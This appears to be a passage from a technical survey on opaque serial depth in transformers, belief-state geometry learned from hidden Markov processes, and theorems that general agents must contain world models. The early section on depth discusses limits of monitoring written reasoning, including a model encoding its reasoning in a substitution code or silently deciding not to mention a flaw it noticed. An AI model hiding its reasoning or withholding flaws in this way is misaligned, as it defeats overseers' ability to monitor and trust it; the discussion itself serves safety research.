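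Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) refined the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, they give the approximate formula *L* × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17), with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the width adds 400. If the same model reasoned in vectors for 10,000 steps, its depth would be about 86 million.

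Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over recent years. They note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, and that some reports describe Astra as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this allows for a two- or threefold increase in depth over the models just before Astra, but they consider it unclear why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

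### From silent depth to readable text

A limit on silent depth forces a model to write out its reasoning only if the task needs more depth than the limit allows, and there are almost no proofs that a task does. According to Fortnow's account of VP ≠ VNP, theorists still cannot show that counting the solutions to NP problems requires polynomial-size circuits deeper than about (log *n*)². For a million input bits, (log₂ *n*)² is about 400, before constant factors, while the depth bound for even the smallest Gemma 3 is in the thousands. So theory cannot rule out a circuit for this task shallow enough to fit inside a single pass, even though the task is far harder than most of what people ask of a model.

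In practice, the premise about the task must come from conjecture or experiment. Researchers can prevent a model from writing out its reasoning and see whether it fails. If it does, this model, as trained, relies on its written steps for the task, but further training might compress them. Sheffield and colleagues point to work that trains models to do several written steps in one pass. Such training makes better use of the architecture's depth without changing it.

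The numbers are also not counts of reasoning steps. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its bound allows more than 170 steps per layer, most of them additions inside large sums. The high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, comes from long chains of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard it as a flaw in their definition. The measure is better suited to comparing designs than to deciding whether a particular model can do a particular piece of reasoning internally.

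Even when information must pass through the text, the argument does not show that people will be able to read it. A model that replaced every word with another according to a fixed code would satisfy the same bound. There is reason to expect readable reasoning because developers first train models to predict human writing, so the models start out using words roughly as people do. Later training rewards whatever text leads to right answers and may weaken this tendency.

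The calculated depth therefore depends on which points are called interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth of a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it up to 48 times. If the intermediate drafts count as interpretable, the depth is 23,571, about 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they don't, it is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

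Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the computation from the text alone. The other is to ask what training optimised the text to do. Sheffield and colleagues use a version of the second that developers can apply before training. Tokens count as a bottleneck if the model first learned them from human-understandable material, nobody has added outputs that lack a human-understandable meaning, and nobody has retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else, such as its own activations. This rule makes the measure easy to apply, but it still counts text that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning, so a low score does not guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

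A model does not have to write out its reasoning for a task that fits within its silent depth, and this can include the part of a larger task that matters most for safety. A model may need to write pages of intermediate results that a complicated program depends on, but it may need only one pass to decide not to mention a flaw it has noticed, in which case its reason for the omission need not appear in the text.

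## Predicting a hidden process: the beliefs a predictor must hold

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, and the best possible prediction is usually a set of probabilities, not a single answer. *Computational mechanics* is a theory of what a system must remember about the past to predict as well as possible. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), it grew out of methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the theory's central idea in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the main theorems in *Computational Mechanics* (2001).

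### Causal states

Suppose a process emits a random symbol at each step, with statistics that do not change over time. Two pasts are equivalent if every future, however long, has the same probability after either one. The classes of equivalent pasts are called *causal states*. They are the probabilistic version of Myhill–Nerode classes, using the probability of each continuation instead of whether it is accepted.

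An optimal predictor's state must determine the causal state, except after pasts that have probability zero. Suppose a predictor is in the same state after pasts from two different causal states. It must make the same forecast after both, and its best forecast is the average of the two correct ones, weighted by how often each applies. An average of two different distributions is always more uncertain than the two are on average, so this predictor is not optimal. For example, suppose the next symbol is certain after half of the pasts and a fair coin toss after the rest. A predictor that separates the two cases has 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, while one that merges them forecasts 75% against 25% every time and has 0.81 bits.

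This proof concerns prediction of the whole future. A system that had to predict only the next symbol, once, could merge causal states that differ only in their predictions for later symbols, but a recurrent network cannot, because it has to keep predicting from the state it carries. As in the Myhill–Nerode proof, if two pasts left the network in the same state, it would make the same forecasts at each step of any continuation. Multiplying the forecast probabilities of a continuation's symbols gives the probability of the whole continuation. So if the forecasts are all correct, each continuation has the same probability after both pasts, and the two pasts belong to the same causal state.

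The *statistical complexity* of a process is the entropy of its causal states,

*C_μ* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of causal state *i*. An optimal predictor's state determines the causal state, so its own entropy is at least *C_μ*. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that any optimal predictor with exactly this entropy has the causal states themselves, under other names.

In the *golden mean process*, a 0 is never followed by another 0, and after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. The number of allowed strings runs 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 as the length increases, and the ratio of neighbouring terms approaches the golden ratio. Only the last symbol affects the future, so there are two causal states, *S₁* after a 1 and *S₀* after a 0. The process enters *S₀* only from *S₁*, on half of its steps from that state, so *S₀* is half as probable as *S₁*. Their probabilities are 1/3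 for *S₀* and 2/3 for *S₁*, which gives a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, the value also given in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014).

Most of this memory cannot be recovered from the future output. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) calculates that the past and future of the golden mean process share only log₂ 3 − 4/3 ≈ 0.252 bits of information. Both states can emit a 1, and the process is in *S₁* afterward either way, so even someone who saw the entire future could not always tell which state it had started in. A predictor must still distinguish the states because it has to predict the next symbol before seeing it.

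### How evidence moves a belief

One symbol reveals the state of the golden mean process, but usually a symbol gives only partial evidence. In a *hidden Markov model*, a process moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move, and an observer sees only the symbols. A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. Write it as a row of probabilities η, and let *T⁽ˣ⁾* be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. When the observer sees *x*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

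η′ = η*T⁽ˣ⁾* / (η*T⁽ˣ⁾***1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. In one version, at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

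| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. This shape is called a *simplex*, and with four hidden states it is a tetrahedron. Each letter has a fixed rule that maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner. Over many letters, the reachable points form a fractal made of three distorted copies of itself, one for each possible last letter.

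In Mess3, different points in the triangle also give different probabilities for the next letter, so each reachable belief is a separate causal state. A three-state machine can generate the process, but an optimal predictor must distinguish infinitely many beliefs.

### Finding the fractal in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this theory to predict what they would find inside a network. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and a width of 64, to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. Its context held up to ten letters, so there were 88,572 possible inputs. For each input, the researchers calculated the correct belief from the process alone and recorded the 64 activations in the last layer. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that best matched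 the three probabilities in the belief.

The regression produced a clear image of the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02. Shai and colleagues ran several controls to test whether a regression from 64 numbers could have drawn any shape. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the letters, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

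The second process, RRXOR, is a better test than Mess3 of whether the network stores more than its next prediction, because in Mess3 the next-letter probabilities already determine the belief. RRXOR repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer who does not know where the groups of three begin passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities.

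No single layer of the transformer trained on RRXOR contained these beliefs in linear form, but a regression on all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true beliefs (*R²* = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (*R²* = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next output. However, the regression had more freedom to fit the beliefs here, with at least 256 activations and at most 2,046 possible inputs.

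### What a transformer need not carry

In theory, a recurrent network must keep the distinctions between causal states, but it need not keep them in any particular format. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts RRXOR perfectly, but its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. The linear geometry is therefore an empirical finding about networks trained by gradient descent. The experiment did not test whether the trained transformers use the geometry to update their beliefs.

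A transformer has to store even less in its final vector. Suppose it has worked out where the groups in RRXOR begin and has just read the first bit of one. The next bit is a fair coin toss whether the first was 0 or 1, so the final vector can be the same in both cases. When the transformer later needs the first bit, it can use attention to look it up. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that a perfect next-token predictor's final vector may not contain enough information to predict the rest of the sequence.

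They also proved that training a model to predict several future tokens separately does not guarantee this either. In RRXOR, for example, each of the two bits after the first is a fair coin toss when taken alone, whatever the first bit was. The first bit determines only whether those two bits are equal (if it was 0) or different (if it was 1).

A different training objective can force the final vector to be a belief state. Hu and colleagues trained a model to predict both the token after an opening and the token before an ending. A model that does this perfectly can generate the rest of the text backwards from its last token, using only the vector for the opening, so that vector must contain everything in the opening that is relevant to what follows. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer so that a small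 second network could predict its next final vector from the current one and the next token. If these predictions and the token predictions are perfect, one can generate the rest of the text from a single vector without looking back at earlier tokens. Both methods in effect restore the bottleneck that attention removes. Teoh and colleagues think the lack of this bottleneck helps explain why ordinary transformers often learn shortcuts that generalise poorly.

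### Updating without a recurrent state

Bayes' rule computes each new belief from the previous one, whereas an attention layer adds up separate contributions from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how this difference should affect the beliefs and tests the prediction on one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

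They started with the belief before any letters and added a correction for each letter, calculated as if it were the only one seen. A letter matters less the longer ago it appeared, because the process may have changed state since. If *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a correction from *n* steps ago is multiplied by (1 − 3*x*)*ⁿ*. The trained network's attention weights followed this formula closely.

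When *x* = 0.15 and a state emits its own letter with probability 0.6, the two methods give the following probabilities for the first state.

| Letters seen | Bayes' rule | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A, A, A | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A repeated indefinitely | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum counts repeated evidence too heavily and produces a different fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues found this fractal in the activations just after the attention step. The small network that follows warped it into approximately the correct one.

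The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If *x* is more than 1/3, 1 − 3*x* is negative, and the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce both signs. Transformers with one head predicted these processes worse, and those with two learned to use one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. The fractal after the attention step matched the theory closely when states emitted their own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range.

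### More complicated processes and ordinary text

For realistic data, a full belief state would have far more coordinates than a model has activations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to represent the same information with fewer numbers. The researchers ran five small processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so nothing in a token revealed that it had five parts. A joint belief about all five processes needs 242 numbers, but if the processes are independent once the tokens are known, five separate beliefs of two numbers each contain the same information.

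The transformers learned the compact version. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas the joint version would have needed 135. Models wide enough to hold all 242 numbers gave similar results. When the researchers added dependencies that the ten numbers could not capture, the models still learned roughly the compact version first and added dimensions later, predicting less accurately in the meantime. Training therefore favours separate beliefs even where the task does not require them.

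Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the idea on text closer to real language. Jerpelea steered a language model along one of eight directions in its activations while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction followed a hidden process in which the eight directions formed a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the process and the writing model's exact probabilities.

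A linear probe recovered these beliefs with an *R²* of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an *R²* of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and the remaining 0.08 seems to come from knowing how the directions follow one another. Consistent with this, the two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where that knowledge doesn't help.

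Existing language models also show structured geometry when they predict series of numbers, but they do not always update as the ideal observer would. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions settled on a mean of 700 much faster than those of an observer who assumed one fixed bell curve and averaged over the whole series. The model's behavior may be reasonable, because series in real text often change partway through, and a reader who expects this should give recent numbers more weight.

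### Forgetting what rarely matters

No trained model predicts perfectly, and a nearly optimal predictor can discard a lot of information. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a bit that appeared much earlier. A model that doesn't retain that bit incurs one extra bit of loss on each such token. This raises its average loss by only 0.0001 bits per token, which would be hard to detect.

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved a general result of this kind in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. If the past and future of a process share *I* bits of information, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an average error of at most *I*/ℓ, measured in extra bits per symbol compared with a predictor that sees the whole past. To see why, let *e_k* be this error for a window of *k* symbols. The information that the past gives about the next ℓ symbols is *e₀* + *e₁* + … + *e*₍ℓ₋₁₎,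 which cannot exceed *I*. A longer window never makes the best prediction worse, so *e*_ℓ is no larger than any of these ℓ terms and is therefore at most *I*/ℓ.

For a hidden Markov model with a million states, *I* is at most 20 bits. The last 200 symbols are then enough to predict within 0.1 bits per symbol of the optimum, even if the process has dependencies that last forever. Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error is a poor measure of whether a model has captured long-range structure. But the short-window predictor may be enormous. A lookup table for 200 binary symbols needs about 10⁶⁰ entries, so limits on size can rule it out.

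A predictor can also merge beliefs that are merely close together. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) divides the simplex into small boxes and bounds the accuracy lost by treating all the beliefs in a box alike. For Mess3, boxes with sides of 0.01 reduce the infinitely many beliefs to at most 10,000 groups, and the paper's formula bounds the loss at about 0.08 bits per symbol. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) treats choosing what to merge as a lossy compression problem, where the goal is to find the simplest states that lose no more than a given amount of predictive information.

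So low average loss does not imply that a model distinguishes any particular pair of causal states. The model is most likely to keep the distinctions that come up often and make a large difference to its predictions.

### Less memory with quantum states

The proof of the minimum also assumes that two physical states of a memory are either identical or fully distinguishable. Quantum states can overlap, so no measurement reliably tells them apart. *Occam's Quantum Razor* (Gu, Wiesner and colleagues, 2011) proved that whenever a process's statistical complexity exceeds the information its past and future share, a quantum model can generate the same statistics with less memory.

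For each causal state, they define a quantum state that combines all the possible next steps. Each step is weighted by the square root of its probability. For the golden mean process, this gives

|*S₁*⟩ = √½ |emit 1, go to *S₁*⟩ + √½ |emit 0, go to *S₀*⟩

|*S₀*⟩ = |emit 1, go to *S₁*⟩

Measuring either state yields a symbol and the next state with the correct probabilities. The two states overlap because both include the step "emit 1, go to *S₁*". A classical memory must fully distinguish *S₁* from *S₀* even though their futures partly coincide, whereas the quantum memory distinguishes them only partly.

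| Golden mean process | Bits |
|---|---|
| Information shared by past and future | 0.252 |
| Memory of the quantum model | 0.550 |
| Memory of the best classical model | 0.918 |

The shared information is still a lower bound for any quantum model. These figures are averages that apply when many copies run in parallel and can be compressed together, but a single classical machine still needs two states.

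The advantage can be much larger. One example is a coin in a box, where each shake turns the coin over with probability *p*. Unless *p* is exactly ½, the best classical model needs a full bit to record which side is up, even if that side hardly affects the next result. Gu and colleagues calculate that for *p* between 0.4 and ½, a quantum system with one bit of entropy could simulate ten such coins.

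The quantum model of the golden mean process still separates the two causal states, since it represents them with different quantum states. But the best possible measurement identifies the causal state only 87% of the time, so a system can predict perfectly even if no decoder can reliably recover the causal state from it.

Today's language models run on classical hardware, so the classical minimum applies to them, but they can represent some beliefs in fewer dimensions than a classical model would need. Some processes that a single quantum bit can generate would need infinitely many hidden states in a classical model. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on such a process. Linear maps from the activations recovered the changing state of the quantum bit, and fitted it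 better than they fitted the beliefs of a classical approximation based on the last three symbols. Networks with random weights gave a poor fit. The trained networks are still classical, and store the few coordinates that describe the quantum bit as ordinary numbers. This takes fewer dimensions, but each different belief still needs its own pattern of activations.

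## Reaching many goals: whether a capable agent must have a world model

A predictor reports what will probably happen, so it is unsurprising that it must store information about the process it predicts. The need is less obvious for an agent, which only has to achieve goals. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that agents can act intelligently by reacting to what they sense. Many later agents are *model-free*, which means their designers train them to choose actions without building in a component that predicts the effects. Such an agent might still end up with a *world model*, meaning information from which one can recover how the environment responds to actions. Several theorems give conditions under which it must have one.

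### Thermostats and other regulators

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, as a thermostat responds to the weather. The state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, such as the temperature of a room. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, so that the outcomes vary as little as possible.

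Suppose that in some weather the thermostat chooses at random between an action that leads to 20 degrees and one that leads to 21. The outcomes would vary less if it always chose the action leading to the temperature that is more common overall, or always chose the same one if both are equally common, so choosing at random is not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system and concluded that the brain, as far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must model its environment.

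The proof is valid, but it uses "model" in a very weak sense. If the best policy is to keep a door bolted whatever the weather, the action is a constant function of the weather, so the bolt counts as a model of the weather. The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. And because entropy measures only variation, a thermostat that holds the room at exactly 50 degrees counts as optimal, even if that is the wrong temperature.

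*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repaired the argument by having information arrive in two rounds. The regulator first sees some data and decides what to remember. It learns which of many games it has to play only after that. For example, a forecaster reads her instruments in the evening, leaves herself a note and throws the readings away. If she only has to decide next morning whether to take an umbrella, a one-bit note is enough. But if customers may offer her bets on rain at any odds, her notes must differ whenever the readings imply different probabilities of rain, because some bet is worth taking at one probability and not at the other.

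Wentworth's theorem applies when any two different beliefs about the system require different play in at least one game. An optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must then store exactly the belief state, in some encoding. Other optimal regulators may store more, but their memory still determines the belief state. The morning's bet plays the same role here as a distinguishing continuation in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

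Control engineers were meanwhile studying controllers that keep an error at zero even when the system's parameters change slightly. Francis and Wonham (1975) proved in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* that such a controller must receive feedback about the error and must contain a model, which here means a copy of the dynamics that generate the external signals.

For example, suppose a steady draught removes 5 units of heat from a room. A heater that supplies 10 units per degree of error settles half a degree too cold, because with no error it would supply no heat. The usual remedy is to add a running total of past errors to the heater's output. This total stops changing only when the error is zero, and then keeps supplying the 5 units. In general, a controller with zero error gets no signal from its sensor, so the controller itself must generate whatever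 cancels the disturbance. A heater fixed at 5 units would also work until the draught changed, but a running total can hold any constant, which makes it a model of constant signals. To cancel a daily wave in temperature, the controller needs a part that can oscillate with a period of 24 hours.

The principle requires a controller to contain a copy only of the outside signals' dynamics, not a model of everything it affects. Wonham (2018) asserts this for a very general class of systems, linear or not. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) proves that any autonomous system with such an internal model can also be interpreted as a particular kind of Bayesian reasoner. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model, and prove a theorem about how an observer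 can interpret any agent that regulates successfully. The more recent theorems give a stronger result than an interpretation an observer may adopt, because they show that one can extract knowledge of the true environment from the agent.

### Adapting to changed environments

*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough family of interventions on its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model describes which variables influence which.

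Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an environment that stays the same. A car's fuel level and the needle of its gauge normally rise and fall together. An agent that only drives this car can rely on the pattern without knowing which causes the other. If someone jams the needle, the agent needs to know that the fuel moves the needle and not the reverse.

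### Goals that reveal a probability

The 2025 theorem concerns an agent that has to reach many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. The environment has finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state *s* and chooses an action *a*, and the environment moves to state *s′* with probability *P(s′ | s, a)*. This probability does not depend on earlier states or actions. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

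A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of *n* simple goals, or a choice between several sequences of at most that length. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent is any deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, it succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

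Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push and then falls shut. An auditor who does not know this probability gives the robot an either-or goal. The robot must press a green or a red button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so its best choice is the button for the likelier result.

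| *k* | Opens at most *k* times | Opens more than *k* times | Best button | Buttons allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red | red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green | green |

An optimal robot switches to green at *k* = 3, so the auditor estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. The auditor needs to see only the robot's first action each time, so the robot never has to push the door. With 100 pushes instead of ten, an optimal robot switches at 30, and the auditor can find the switch in seven questions by halving the range each time.

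Each push adds two simple goals (push the door, then get a certain result) and the button adds one, so *m* pushes make a goal of depth 2*m* + 1. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P* with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, let *k* be the number at which the agent switches. The agent accepts "at most *k*" but rejects "at most *k* − 1", so, given its failure rate, the results "at most *k*" and "*k* or more" must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A standard inequality then limits how far *k* can be from the average number of successes, *mP*. For *P* = 0.3, the largest possible errors are as follows.

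| Attempts | Depth *n* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on long enough goals must encode accurate probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a model-free agent to be general does not avoid the difficulty of learning a world model.

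The argument depends on repetition, which turns a probability into a count that the auditor can compare with a known number. The auditor can't make this comparison for an agent whose goals concern only its next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach each set of states, and the auditor can't infer from that ranking how likely any action is to succeed. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. Richens and colleagues used this case to prove that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent place no limits on any single transition probability. Brooks could therefore still be right about agents whose goals are few or immediate.

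### Recovering a model by experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. An algorithm then presented them with choices between a run of successes and a run of failures, and calculated the transition probabilities from their choices alone.

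| Longest goals | Average error, 500 steps | Average error, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The extraction still worked, which suggests that the worst-case premise is stricter than necessary in practice.

However, each agent already had a world model, because it estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method, not whether competence requires a model. The remaining errors are about as large as one would expect from the errors in the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03.

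### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the theorem's assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin to pick its button achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, without any information about the door. The theorem therefore cannot hold for random agents with a failure rate of ½ or more. Cifuentes proved that it holds below ½, with somewhat larger errors. For *P* = 0.3, 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

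Cifuentes also proved that the theorem holds when the agent sees its surroundings only partly, or not at all. An agent that cannot tell any states apart does not know when it has reached the door, but it can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. No agent could do better, because the goals have no time limit. The agent's only real decision is which button to press first, and for that it needs the probability. The result requires goals that refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can be optimal and know nothing. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might also make the theorem false.

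The third extension reduces the size of the goals. An either-or goal about 100 pushes, written out as a list of sequences, covers all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible series of results. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two sequences, such as a choice between *r* openings in a row and *s* failures in a row, are enough. For failure rates below ½, the error then shrinks roughly as log *n* / *n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the general bound.

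These goals are much shorter to write down, but they make the premise harder to check. At *P* = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers 29 openings in a row to 100 failures in a row, and prefers the 100 failures to 30 openings. These two preferences place *P* between 0.297 and 0.302. But each of these runs has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, so nobody could measure whether an agent's success rate on them is close to the best possible. On the original goals, the best success rate is always at least ½.

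### Average performance and fair bets

Requiring low regret on *every* goal is demanding. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires it only on average over the either-or goals, and allows agents to randomize their choices. With one choice of a constant in the proof, the average error is at most about 1.73/√*m* + 1.5*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts and *r* is the average regret. The second term does not shrink as the goals get longer, so with an average regret of 1%, the bound never falls below 1.5 percentage points.

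That can be a lot in a large environment. With 1,000 states, the probabilities of the possible next states average 0.001. An agent that always bets that a transition is rare would have an average regret of about 0.001, yet the auditor would estimate every probability as zero. Low average regret shows knowledge only if enough of the questions have informative answers. For the theorems about partial observation, Nayebi therefore requires that the right answer be a confident yes on a definite share of tests and a confident no on another.

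In those theorems, a test consists of a series of actions and an event that might follow, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen. Each event has some probability of following its actions, given the history so far, and Nayebi calls the list of all these probabilities the *predictive state*. It extends the causal state to processes that the agent can influence. An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly on tests where the event's probability is far from ½.

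Nayebi proved, using a pair of small environments, that even perfect answers to all such bets may not identify the predictive state. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a red card with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another, and opening it permanently settles the card's color. The right bet is red in both worlds, and no other test separates them because nobody can reseal the envelope and draw the card again. Pushing a door is different because one can repeat it from the same state.

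Nayebi addresses this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Offering *K* different tickets for the same event reveals roughly where the agent switches from the bet to the ticket. The average squared error is then at most 2*r* + 1/(4*K*²). With ten tickets, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 1%. So how much an agent must know about the same events can depend on which questions it is asked.

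Nayebi also quantified the regret that forgetting causes. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a certain event has probability 0.75 after one and 0.25 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so its regret on this pair averages at least one third. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can merge such histories. This extends the doorkeeper's argument to agents that perform well but not optimally.

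Nayebi also concludes that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and neither keeps any unneeded distinctions, their memories must be the same up to relabelling. If the right bets depend on a hidden condition that can change, an agent's memory must track that condition. Nayebi compares such a record to emotion, but this is an interpretation that the theorem does not support.

### Agents that must find out where they are

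In the earlier theorems about competence across environments, the agent receives a label identifying its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) removes this label. It considers two environments in which every nearly optimal agent must pass through the same state but then act differently in each. The agent's action depends only on its memory and its goal. If its memory at that state had the same distribution in both environments, it would often act wrongly in at least one of them. So an agent with small enough regret in both must have a different distribution of memory in each when it reaches that state.

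An experiment tested the idea in a small grid called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether it should reach the upper or the lower end, but in half of the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, less than the 50% it could have achieved by guessing one arm and sticking to it. An agent that saw its last few steps succeeded 88% of the time, and recurrent networks 75% to 78%.

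At the first visit to the fork, a linear probe on any agent's activations could not detect whether the controls were swapped. After an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time. This result is consistent with the idea behind the theorem but does not quite test it, because no agent in ForkWorld can have regret as small as the theorem requires. Nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped, so every agent has to guess at first.

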